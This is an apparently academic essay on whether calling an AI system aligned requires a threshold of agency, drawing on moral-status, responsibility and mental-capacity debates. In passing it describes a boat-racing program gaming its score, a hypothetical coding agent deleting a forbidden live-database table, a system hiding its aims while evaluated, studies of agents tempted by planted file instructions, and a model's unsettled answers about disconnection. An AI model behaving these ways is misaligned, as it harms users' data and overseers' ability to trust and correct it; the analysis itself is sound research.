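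If "aligned" has a maximum standard, then strictly speaking hardly any system is aligned, and a system that ignores even one instruction is misaligned. Researchers rarely use the word this strictly, but that doesn't rule out a maximum standard, because people often apply such words loosely. Kennedy and McNally give the example of calling a theatre empty when a few seats are taken. How far a system can fall short and still be called "aligned" is vague, and it depends on what the speaker needs the system for.

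Whether an agent is "aligned enough" depends on what it is used for. An agent might be aligned enough to work on a test copy of a database but not on the live one. Its degree of alignment is the same in both cases, but the engineer needs more when customers' records are at risk. So the standard for "aligned enough" shifts even if the standard for "aligned" doesn't. LaCroix wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. They can ask this without giving up the idea of complete alignment, just as a carpenter can ask whether a board is straight enough for a shelf without giving up the idea of a perfectly straight board.

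The comparison with "straight" fails in one respect. Kennedy and McNally observe that a door that isn't open is closed, and a table that isn't wet is dry. But the thermostat with a faulty sensor seems to be off the scale of alignment, just as a number is neither wet nor dry. A table can be wet or dry because it has a surface that water can cover. On a motivational definition, a system is on the scale of alignment only if it has aims to compare with its principal's, and we can't tell from grammar which systems have aims.

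## Why degree of alignment is not degree of agency

An honest bookkeeper and an embezzling one can have the same training, plan equally far ahead and work equally well without supervision. They are then agents to the same degree, but only the honest one wants what her employer wants. *Match* here means how closely a system's aims fit its principal's, by any chosen measure of fit. If agency and match can vary separately, we can place systems on a grid with agency on one axis and match on the other.

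| | Poor match | Good match |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | A bookkeeper who embezzles | A bookkeeper who wants accurate accounts |
| Low agency | A game-playing program that crashes its boat in circles to score points | A robot vacuum cleaner that switches itself on when the floor is dusty |

The boat is a real case. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program trained on the racing game CoastRunners that, instead of finishing the course, exploited a bug to score highly by crashing around in circles. It could do nothing outside the game, so most accounts of agency would rank it far below any bookkeeper, but it pursued the wrong goal very consistently. The vacuum cleaner is about as limited, but it works towards a clean floor, which is what its owner wants. The thermostat may not belong on the grid, but if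 it does, it belongs at the bottom edge.

We can give an example of each combination of high or low agency with high or low alignment, so neither quantity determines the other. They could still correlate in practice, for instance if the training that makes systems better agents also brought their aims closer to ours. Some evidence points against this, but it concerns capability (how well systems do at tasks), not agency itself.

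Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, adapted 89 tasks for coding agents. They moved a necessary piece of information from each instruction to a file or message that the agent would probably come across while working, and put an irrelevant instruction next to it, such as one to create an extra file. A well-aligned agent would use the missing information and ignore the irrelevant instruction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved about the same share of the original tasks (73% and 70%), but scored 23% and 72% for "task alignment". Qwen-3.6-35B solved only 31% of the original tasks and scored 37%. Across all ten models in the study, the rank correlation between the share of original tasks solved and the task alignment score works out at about −0.06.

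*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a similar figure for 12 models that emailed one another in a simulated market. The correlation between a model's profit when it ran a business alone and how often it sent misaligned emails was −0.07. With so few models, a study could easily miss a correlation of 0.5, so these studies are evidence only against a very strong link. Profit is also an imperfect measure of agency. Boddy and Joseph object that benchmarks conflate agency with intelligence, and this applies to Vending-Bench, the business simulation used to rank the models by profit.

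### Multiplying agency by match

The simplest way to make the proportional view precise is to multiply the two quantities:

$$V = a \times m$$

Here $a$ is agency and $m$ is match, both from 0 to 1, and $V$ is the extent to which "aligned" applies. Suppose a working thermostat has $a = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, and an embezzler has $a = 1$ and $m = 0.1$. Both get $V = 0.1$, so someone who saw only $V$ couldn't tell which of the two was likely to steal.

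The score also rises with agency, whatever the agent's aims. If the embezzler's agency rises from 0.5 to 1 and her match stays at 0.1, her score doubles, though her employer is worse off. We could fix this by letting match run from −1 to 1, as Kendall's correlation does, so that an agent with opposed aims scores lower as its agency grows. But a score near zero could then mean either that a strong agent agrees with its principal about half the time or that the system is hardly an agent.

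Defenders of the proportional view have a better reply, which is that a system is aligned to degree $am$ and misaligned to degree $a(1-m)$. The thermostat then scores 0.1 and 0, while the embezzler scores 0.1 and 0.9. This distinguishes the two and allows the thermostat to be mostly neither aligned nor misaligned. However, the reply succeeds only because the two scores contain the original quantities. They add up to $a$, and dividing the first score by that sum gives $m$. It would be simpler to report agency and match directly, and anyone who wanted to know how far a system's aims fit its principal's would look only at match.

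Mavali and colleagues' score for task alignment is also a product, and it hides differences between agents in the same way. They multiply *cue utilization* (how often an agent completes the task after seeing the missing information) by *distraction resistance* (how often it ignores the irrelevant instruction). Neither factor measures agency. GPT-5.5 got 85% and 27%, for a product of 23%, and GLM-5 got 66% and 38%, for 25%. The products are almost equal, but GPT-5.5 was better at using the missing information and worse at ignoring the irrelevant instruction. Mavali and colleagues sensibly publish both factors next to the product.

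Another option is to treat agency as the *weight* of a verdict. The thermostat would have a full match, but this would count for little. Weights are useful for summarising several systems at once. If a company has the thermostat and the embezzler, their average match is 0.55, but the average weighted by agency is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18,$$

which is closer to how the company should feel about its situation. Even so, agency is only a rough guide to how much a verdict matters. A simple program that controls a dam deserves more weight than a brilliant one that plays Go, because it can do more damage. Weighting also leaves each system's own verdict unchanged, so it fits the two-part view better than the proportional view.

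### Errors of incapacity and errors of aim

Errors in the accounts may mean that the bookkeeper can't add up or that she is stealing. People can easily mistake inability for bad aims, or the reverse, and some definitions of alignment make this more likely. Askell and colleagues define honesty at its most basic as giving accurate information, so what a model knows affects how honest it seems. They also found that simple interventions such as their prompt helped larger models more. The prompt may have given large models better aims, or they may just have understood it better. Askell and colleagues suspect that it confused the small models, which tended to do worse on other tasks when given it.

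People can also mistake incapacity for a good aim. A coding agent that ignores everything it reads has perfect distraction resistance. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences meant to stop agents from following stray instructions, and found that the defences often also stopped agents from using information they needed. An evaluator who measured only distraction resistance would have concluded that the defences made the agents better aligned.

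Cognitive scientists face a similar problem when they test for abilities, so they distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. A child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a model may fail a test because it can't produce the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show that it has the ability. A single success or failure therefore doesn't establish whether an ability is present, and we should be at least as careful when we infer a system's aims from its behavior.

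Observing more behaviour may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as the result of a *reward function*, which represents what someone wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. This is trivial, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Their more surprising result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. If we reverse both what someone wants and how she plans, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation is only slightly more complicated. For example, an honest bookkeeper behaves exactly like a would-be embezzler who always picks the action that serves her aims worst.

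Nobody would believe this about a real bookkeeper. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because of assumptions about how people plan, which we can't get from observing behaviour alone. Their proof concerns human preferences, but it doesn't depend on the subject being human, and our assumptions about planning are probably less reliable for AI systems. However, developers have evidence besides behaviour. They know how they trained a model and can examine its internal activations, although they need assumptions to interpret this evidence too.

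### The "hot mess" study

A system with a wrong aim should presumably fail in the same direction each time, while an unreliable one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme, used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how language models fail. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions don't further any goal.

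They gave a model the same task about 30 times or more and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The study's main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of the error that comes from variance.

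Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step.

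The clearest result is that, across all these tasks and models, the random share of the error was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about equally accurate, but their errors were considerably more random. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the increase seen in longer attempts. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the random share, but this is little help to a coding agent, which can't average several attempts at an action such as deleting a table.

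The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share of the error stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the experiment with the mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the larger models' remaining errors were more random.

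Hägele and colleagues also include an earlier survey of 15 people, in which separate groups ranked 60 AI systems, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it is weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still expect trouble from systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen training objective. They note that bias can be measured only where the correct result is well defined, which makes open-ended or hidden goals hard to study this way.

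### Whether random errors show low agency

It is tempting to read error-incoherence as a measure of how far a system falls short of being an agent. The arithmetic shows why this is a mistake. For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues recorded whether the model's code passed each test and calculated squared errors. If a model passes a particular test with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{Error} = 1-p.$$

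For a single test, dividing the variance by the error gives $p$, so error-incoherence equals the success rate. We can apply the same formula to three thermostats.

| Thermostat | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Never right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The best thermostat has the most "incoherent" errors, meaning that random error makes up a larger share of its total error than for any other thermostat. It is also far more goal-directed than the thermostat that switches at random, which scored zero on the measure based on predicting a system's choices. So a system can pursue a goal strongly even when a large share of its error is random. This doesn't by itself explain the result about length, because the shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate.

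*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the forum writer RobertM, makes related objections. A very high share of a model's error can be random even when the error is tiny, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that consistent errors needn't come from a wrong aim. The smallest models in the experiment with the mathematical function missed the minimum because they couldn't find it. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

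Random errors can have several causes. One bookkeeper occasionally hits the wrong key. Another wants accurate accounts on some days and her employer's money on others. A third checks invoices at random so that suppliers can't predict which ones. Only the second has unstable aims, and the third is arguably the best planner. A commenter on RobertM's post makes the same point about games, where the best strategy is often to randomise.

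The study also compares separate attempts, so it doesn't measure how consistent a model is within a single attempt. Suppose a coding agent picked an aim at random at the start of each job and then pursued it single-mindedly for ten hours. Its errors would look random across jobs, but during any one job it would be a determined agent, possibly with a very bad aim.

Another commenter defends the paper by arguing that if models acquired strong general abilities before the right aims, we should expect them to fail consistently, because they would be good at getting the wrong thing. Random failures are therefore some evidence that this hasn't happened. The inference seems right, but the evidence is weak for future systems. RobertM replies that a system hiding its aims could look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

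*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, suggests a way to separate errors of incapacity from errors of aim. Suppose the coding agent deletes the table the engineer put off limits. It may have lost track of her instruction during a long job, failed to check which database it was using, or understood the situation and deleted the table anyway. We can rerun the job and repeat the instruction just before the agent acts. If it now leaves the table alone, it had probably lost track. If it doesn't, we can give it an easy way to ask for more information. The failure would point to a wrong aim only if it persisted after both changes.

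The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the effect of length, but nobody has yet run these tests on the study's data. The tests would be worth running but not conclusive, because a reminder can also work as a warning. An embezzler who gets a note about company policy just before making a transfer may decide against it, even if she hadn't forgotten the policy.

### Systems with unstable aims

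Agency and match aren't completely independent, because an agent whose preferences keep changing may have no ranking to compare with its principal's.

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two outcomes and picks the one the engineer prefers with probability $q$. Its *consistency* on that pair is $c = |2q - 1|$, which is 1 if it always makes the same choice and 0 if it chooses at random. Its expected agreement with the engineer, minus its expected disagreement, is $2q - 1$, which is either $c$ or $-c$. Averaging over all pairs gives a limit on Kendall's correlation:

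$$|\text{expected } \tau| \le \text{average } c$$

An agent with an average consistency of 0.2 must therefore have an expected match between −0.2 and 0.2, so it can't be very well aligned or very badly misaligned. This range narrows as consistency falls, and at zero consistency the expected match must be 0. A completely consistent agent can have an expected match anywhere from −1 to 1.

Even a consistent agent may lack a ranking, because its preferences can form a cycle. If they cycle through three outcomes, the agent can agree with the engineer's ranking on at most two of the three pairs, so its match on these outcomes can't exceed 0.33.

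The limit on match comes from the stability of a system's preferences, which is close to what Boddy and Joseph call preference rigidity. Other dimensions of agency don't restrict match in this way. A vacuum cleaner can't plan far ahead, but its preference for a clean floor can be perfectly stable.

A principal also wants some of an agent's preferences to change. Boddy and Joseph suggest that a research assistant might benefit from low preference rigidity, so that it stays responsive to its user. If the user switches from wanting a short summary to wanting a long one and the assistant switches too, it still matches the user's preferences as well as before. To avoid counting this as instability, we should compare an agent's choices under the same instructions. Hägele and colleagues did this by repeatedly asking Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it answered differently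 almost every time. If those answers differ in substance and not just in wording, Sonnet 4 may have no settled preference about disconnection to compare with Anthropic's.

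## Whether an alignment verdict needs a threshold of agency

If a language model has no settled preference about being disconnected, it isn't clearly aligned or misaligned with its developer on that question. On the threshold view, the same is true of a thermostat on every question, because it has no aims.

### The argument for a threshold

The best argument for the threshold view starts from the motivational definition of alignment:

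1. To be aligned or misaligned with someone is to have aims that match or conflict with theirs.
2. Only agents have aims.
3. Therefore, something that isn't an agent is neither aligned nor misaligned.

One objection to the first premise is that researchers often call systems misaligned without supposing that they have aims. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, counts racial or sexual bias in a model as value misalignment because nobody intended it. He also describes image classifiers, which developers train by minimising a loss function that measures how far the classifier's guesses are from the correct labels. The loss function only stands in for what the developers want, and on his account a poor stand-in produces misalignment. A defender of the threshold view can reply that this mismatch is between what the developers wanted and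 what they wrote down. Calling it "misalignment" is harmless as long as nobody infers that the classifier wants something. The premise is then true of only one sense of "misalignment", but it is for that sense that we don't know how much agency a verdict needs.

A bookkeeper who doesn't care whether the accounts are accurate is a harder case for the premise. She has no aim that conflicts with her employer's, but she lacks one that she ought to have, and it seems right to call her misaligned. If lacking an aim is enough, though, the thermostat is misaligned too. The difference is that the bookkeeper is capable of caring about accuracy and the thermostat isn't capable of caring about anything, just as we call a person who can't see blind but don't say the same of a stone. We should therefore amend the premise so that a system is also misaligned if it lacks the relevant aim but is the kind of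 thing that could have had it.

Tools and rules have purposes, but this doesn't refute the premise that only agents have aims, because those purposes belong to the people who make or use them. Governments set speed limits to prevent accidents, and people use thermostats to keep rooms warm. If a video site recommends whatever keeps people watching, keeping them watching is the company's aim, and viewers who object to that aim have a complaint against the company.

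A bigger problem is that "agent" has several meanings. If an agent is anything that has a goal, the premise is true by definition, and the threshold lies wherever goals begin. If agency requires more, the premise may be false. Formosa and colleagues hold that a bacterium has basic agency and that current AI systems don't. Combined with the premise, this implies that a bacterium could be misaligned with a patient but a coding agent couldn't be misaligned with an engineer. They also compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because in both cases others imposed their values on them. But such a person still has aims, which can match or conflict with her employer's. It therefore seems better to tie the threshold to having aims, whatever their origin, than to a richer idea of agency.

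Even if both premises are true, they show only that alignment verdicts don't apply to non-agents. The threshold view also claims that verdicts apply *fully* to every agent. That claim requires a further premise, that anything above the minimum level of agency has aims in the full sense, which defenders of the proportional view deny.

### Where the minimum could lie

Bare goal-directedness seems too low a minimum for a motivational verdict, which depends on distinguishing a mistake from a wrong aim. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads six degrees too low. We could say that it is trying to reach 20 degrees and is mistaken about the temperature, or that it is correctly informed and is trying to reach 26. Nothing in its operation favours either description, because it only compares the reading with the setting, and a reading six degrees too low has exactly the same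 effect as a target six degrees too high.

The ability to plan is also the wrong threshold. A dog that snatches a sausage from the table looks only a second or two ahead, but it clearly wants something its owner doesn't want it to have. Planning makes a conflict of aims more dangerous, but it isn't necessary for one.

Acting for reasons, meaning being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them, is too demanding a threshold. It would probably exclude the sheepdog. It would also exclude a system that planned to escape human control but never reflected on why, and many alignment researchers worry about systems of that kind. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts purposefully but doesn't deserve blame, because it isn't subject to moral requirements. Its aim still conflicts with that of the campers, who want to keep their food.

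A better candidate for the threshold is the ability to use the same information for different aims, which is part of what Dung requires of a belief. A coding agent that learns it is connected to the live database can use that fact to make a backup, warn the engineer or leave a table alone. If it deletes the table anyway, its other behaviour can show whether it had understood that the database was live. A robot vacuum cleaner meets the condition to a small degree if it uses one map both to clean the room and to find its charger.

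| System | Bare goal-directedness | Same information, different aims | Planning | Acting for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | No | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Slightly | Very little | No |
| Sheepdog | Yes | Yes | A little | Probably not |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Bookkeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LaCroix argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, since people with complex aims can't coordinate them without it. This doesn't show that alignment verdicts apply only to systems that use language, because his argument is about what it takes to achieve a demanding kind of alignment. He accepts that simple communication is enough to align simple values, and a shepherd's whistles may be an example.

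Some systems can use a piece of information for more aims than others can. So even if this ability is the right minimum, a defender of the threshold view has to explain why the vacuum cleaner's slight ability counts as much as the bookkeeper's.

### Rawls's range property

The political philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem about people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he based human equality on two abilities: having a conception of one's own good and having a sense of justice. People have these abilities to different degrees, but Rawls held that everyone who has them to at least a minimum degree counts equally. He called having the abilities to at least that degree a *range property*. Being inside a circle was his example of such a property, since points inside a circle can be nearer to or farther from its centre, but all are equally inside it.

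If having aims is a range property, we can accept that agency comes in degrees and still hold that verdicts apply fully to every system above the minimum. But we would need a reason to ignore the differences above it. Carter (2011) offers one for people in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*. He argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", which involves attending only to their outward features as agents. For example, an official who gives a voter her ballot paper shouldn't first assess how well she reasons. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) adds that this doesn't require denying that people's abilities differ. Societies create the status of an equal, and he thinks they should attach it to the range property rather than directly to the underlying abilities. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, similarly appeals to a moral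 attitude that we owe to everyone with moral status.

Not everyone who accepts human equality thinks this is settled. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014), not to be confused with Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, ends a paper on the subject with a dilemma. We could accept that differences in rational ability bring some differences in moral status, while people remain equal in another respect. Or we could treat differences above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which call for redistribution but don't change moral status.

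Whether or not these reasons hold for people, they don't carry over to alignment. Carter asks us not to look too closely at one another's abilities because doing so would be disrespectful. An engineer doesn't disrespect a coding agent by examining its internal activations to find out how stable its aims are, and she would be careless not to look if she could. A defender of the threshold view can use the structure of Rawls's idea, but needs a separate reason for treating everything above the minimum alike.

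One possible reason is that comparing two sets of aims requires only that both sets exist and have definite content. The vacuum cleaner's aim of a clean floor may be as definite as the embezzler's aim of taking the money. If so, we can compare either aim with a principal's, and the embezzler's greater intelligence doesn't make the comparison more meaningful. This seems right where aims are definite, but it gives no reason to ignore differences in how definite they are.

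### The argument from dependence

The proportional view has a simple argument in its favour:

1. Having aims is a matter of degree.
2. If something is a matter of degree, so is anything that depends on it.
3. Being aligned or misaligned depends on having aims.
4. Therefore, being aligned or misaligned is a matter of degree, and a system that has aims to a low degree is aligned or misaligned only to a low degree.

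Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, defines agency in a way that supports the first premise. An AI system has agency *to the extent that* it is useful to describe it as having mental states such as beliefs and goals. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to saying that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. But a strong chess program has a lot of agency by the first definition, because it is very useful to describe it as trying to win, and little by the second, because it can't do anything in other environments.

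The usefulness of a description can also vary by degree when the thing described does not. A street map can be more or less useful to a visitor, for example, without the streets existing to a greater or lesser degree. Those who follow Dennett won't see this as a problem for goals, because they think having a goal just is being usefully describable as having one. A realist about goals will want an independent reason to think that having them is a matter of degree. The condition about using information for different aims provides one, since a system can meet it to a greater or lesser extent.

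The second premise is false as a general principle. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, discuss several counterexamples. Whether an aircraft has broken the sound barrier depends on its speed, and whether a student has passed a test depends on her mark. Speeds and marks come in degrees, but a student who gets 90% hasn't passed to a greater degree than one who gets 60%.

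However, Floris and Timmer point out that we can explain where the line falls in these cases. Laws of nature explain why something special happens at the speed of sound, and a school's rules explain why 50% is a pass. They argue that nothing similar explains why moral status should begin at a particular level of ability. The same challenge applies to alignment, because no known law of nature makes aims appear suddenly at some level of complexity, and a convention would only reflect where people had agreed to start using a word. So the counterexamples refute the general principle, but they don't show that alignment is one of the exceptions.

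The argument has another problem, even if its second premise is true. Alignment could come in degrees because having aims does, without the two rising and falling together. Similarly, there must be some sound for a musical note to be in tune or out of tune, but above that minimum, how well it is in tune doesn't depend on how loud it is. A very soft note can be better in tune than a very loud one.

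Defenders of the proportional view could answer that agency is more like having a definite pitch than like loudness. A flute has a clear pitch, a bass drum has a vague one, and a cymbal crash has almost none, so it makes less and less sense to call them in tune. This reply works for the stability of a system's preferences, which limits how well they can match anyone else's. But planning further ahead, or being able to affect more of the world, is like playing louder. A system that gains these abilities without changing its aims is no more or less aligned with its principal than before.

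A low degree of alignment can be understood in two ways. Timmer draws a similar distinction about moral status, between the *weight* of our reasons to protect a being's rights and interests and *which* rights and interests we have reason to protect. "The vacuum cleaner is only slightly aligned with its owner" could mean that the match between them counts for little, or that it covers very few of the things the owner wants. The second meaning is often true of simple agents. The vacuum cleaner has an aim about the floor but none about the owner's wish for a quiet evening. This limits the matters on which we can give a verdict, but the vacuum cleaner's aim for the floor may still match the owner's perfectly.

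### The two-part view

The argument for the two-part view combines parts of the other two:

1. A system can be aligned or misaligned only if it has aims, and this takes some agency.
2. How closely its aims match its principal's is a matter of degree.
3. Two systems that both have aims can match their principals equally well even though one is much more of an agent.
4. Therefore, a verdict requires some agency, but above the minimum the degree of alignment doesn't follow the degree of agency.

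The first premise comes from the argument for a threshold. The second keeps the most appealing part of the proportional view, that verdicts should allow for degrees, but applies the degrees to the match between aims. The example of the honest bookkeeper and the vacuum cleaner supports the third. A very simple machine can completely match the aims of someone who wants only a clean floor from it. Some principals have wishes so complicated that only a sophisticated agent can match them, and one could raise this as an objection to the third premise, but it shows only that certain matches require certain abilities.

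A more worrying objection is that the two-part view only moves the problem to the threshold, since its defenders still have to say where verdicts begin. Whatever level of agency they choose, a critic can describe a system just short of it and ask why such a small difference should take us from no verdict to "badly misaligned". Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, makes this objection to theories of moral status that draw a line at some level of mental ability. He argues that any such line is arbitrary and implausibly ties an insignificant difference in ability to a momentous difference in status.

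The two-part view inherits this problem from the threshold view, but the problem is less serious for alignment because less depends on where the line falls. A being just below the threshold for moral status may lose its protection against being killed. If an AI system falls just short of having aims, the engineer has as much reason to repair it as if it had them, and the people it harms are just as badly off. The engineer only has to describe the fault without mentioning what the system wanted. The problem becomes more serious if a law or contract attaches large consequences to the word "misaligned".

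It is also possible to soften the line. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, describes a principle on which moral status rises in proportion to the relevant properties until they reach a threshold. We could say the same about how far verdicts apply. Let $a$ be a system's agency and $a^*$ the level at which verdicts apply fully. Then the extent to which a verdict applies is

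$$A = \min\left(\frac{a}{a^*},\, 1\right).$$

Suppose a system has an agency of 0.45 and we are unsure whether to set $a^*$ at 0.4 or 0.5. With a sharp threshold, the choice decides whether the system gets a full verdict or none, whereas with the softened one it decides only whether $A$ is 1 or 0.9. The choice is just as arbitrary, but a wrong one has a smaller effect. Floris and Timmer recommend something similar for moral status. They think a threshold should mark only a moderate change in status, and large differences should come from how far beings are from the threshold.

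This version of the two-part view comes closer to the proportional view, because the amount of agency matters below $a^*$. It too therefore needs a numerical measure of agency for simple systems, with all the difficulties of choosing weights. But it avoids the main fault of multiplying agency by match, because it keeps $A$ separate from the match between aims.

Defenders of the proportional view can't avoid thresholds either. Shelly Kagan holds that a being with *any* degree of autonomy has some moral standing, and that its rights get stronger as its autonomy increases. But Floris and Timmer point out that autonomy on his account requires having preferences, choosing between them and setting ends, and that these require enough ability to gather and remember information. So a being must meet a minimum to have any autonomy at all. Similarly, if a system must have aims to at least a slight degree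 to be slightly misaligned, someone still has to say which systems have no aims.

### Degrees of responsibility

Philosophers of moral responsibility have worked out in more detail how a threshold can be combined with degrees. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, imagine two friends who each promise to meet you at the airport and don't come. Marcia is depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both are responsible for letting you down, but Thomas seems more responsible and deserves more blame.

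Coates and Swenson take their minimum from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To be responsible at all, someone must act from a decision process that recognises reasons in an understandable pattern. The process must also respond to a sufficient reason to act differently in at least one possible situation. Marcia meets this minimum, because she knew she ought to come and would have got up if the building had been on fire or someone had offered her a million dollars. Above the minimum, how responsible someone is depends partly on how different the situation would have to be before they responded. Marcia's would have to be very different, while Thomas might have responded if the film had been slightly duller.

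How responsible someone is also depends on how well they recognise reasons. Coates and Swenson compare two shop robbers, aged 14 and 37, who would both have held back if they had known about the security cameras. They are equally easy to deter, but the 14-year-old is less able to appreciate the moral reasons against robbery, so she is less responsible. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all or nothing and say that only blameworthiness comes in degrees. The two pairs of philosophers agree that there is a minimum and that Thomas deserves more blame, but they disagree about whether he is also more responsible.

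The comparison with alignment holds structurally, since responsibility has a minimum and comes in degrees above it. It also suggests that we can usefully ask how much would have to change before the coding agent left the forbidden table alone. One agent might stop if the engineer repeated the instruction, while another might continue despite every warning until she disconnected it.

But the answers have opposite implications. Marcia's behavior was hard to change because of her condition, not because of what she wanted, so she is less to blame. If a coding agent understands the instruction and its behavior is still hard to change, it seems more misaligned, because its resistance may show how strongly it prefers something else.

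*Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (Nelkin, 2016) extends the discussion of difficulty to praise, where the comparison fails in another way. A bookkeeper who resists a strong temptation to steal may earn more of our admiration than one who was never tempted. But an employer has no reason to think the tempted bookkeeper is better aligned, and might reasonably think she is less aligned.

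These differences may explain some of the appeal of the proportional view. A dog that ruins the carpet is less blameworthy than a person who does so deliberately, and it is easy to mistake this for the dog being "less misaligned", even though the dog may be just as determined to dig as the person.

### Degrees of moral status

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. Each of the main positions on alignment has a rough counterpart in the debate about moral status. On Kagan's view, status rises with a being's abilities, so an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests. Tom Regan held that every "subject of a life", a category that includes many animals, has the same status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes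 David DeGrazia's suggestion that status might rise steadily and then level off once a being is a person.

Both debates are about what follows for a judgment when the abilities it depends on come in degrees, so the options in one are a good guide to the options in the other. DeGrazia's proposal has the same structure as the softened threshold.

However, many people want a theory of moral status to make all persons equal, which gives them a strong reason to level off the scale somewhere. Nobody has a comparable reason to want coding agents and bookkeepers to be equally suitable for alignment verdicts. If the scale for alignment levels off, it must be because, past some point, more agency makes no difference to whether there are aims to compare.

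Moral status also has only one scale. A being can have more or less of it, or none, but it can't have negative status. An alignment verdict needs a second scale because a system that clearly has aims may have good or bad ones. So none of the theories of moral status exactly matches the two-part view, and we can't infer an answer about alignment from the theory of status we prefer.

### Legal capacity

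Courts regularly turn an ability that comes in degrees into a yes-or-no ruling. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to assume that an adult can make a particular decision unless someone shows that an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it or communicate a choice. People have these abilities to different degrees, but the court still has to rule that she has capacity or that she doesn't, because either she makes the decision or someone else makes it for her.

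The Act separates the ability to make a decision from the quality of the decision, so an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity. This is close to the two-part view, which separates having aims from having aims that suit the principal. A terrible result is poor evidence that a coding agent only malfunctioned and chose nothing, just as leaving money to a stranger is poor evidence that an old man was confused, even if his relatives are inclined to think so.

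The Act also ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to choose what to eat but not whether to sell her house. Similarly, it may make sense to ask whether a vacuum cleaner is aligned with its owner on the state of the floor but not on the owner's privacy.

The comparison fails because a ruling on capacity changes what people may do. Once a court has ruled, doctors and banks have to act on it, even if another judge might have decided differently. Voting ages are similar. As Floris and Timmer note, almost everyone would agree that 3 is too low and 30 is too high, but the law has to pick a number within a narrower range. An alignment verdict has no such authority of its own. If an evaluator wrongly announces that a system has no aims, the system will go on pursuing them.

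### Whether the threshold depends on the purpose

Courts need a sharp line because they have to make a decision. Perhaps the right threshold for an alignment verdict also depends on how someone wants to use the verdict.

Ascribing an aim to a system can help us *predict* its behaviour even if the system has very little agency. Knowing that the boat-racing program pursues points and not the finish line is useful whether or not it has aims in any deeper sense. Prediction doesn't much need a threshold of agency, because we can rely on an ascribed aim to the degree that it improves our predictions.

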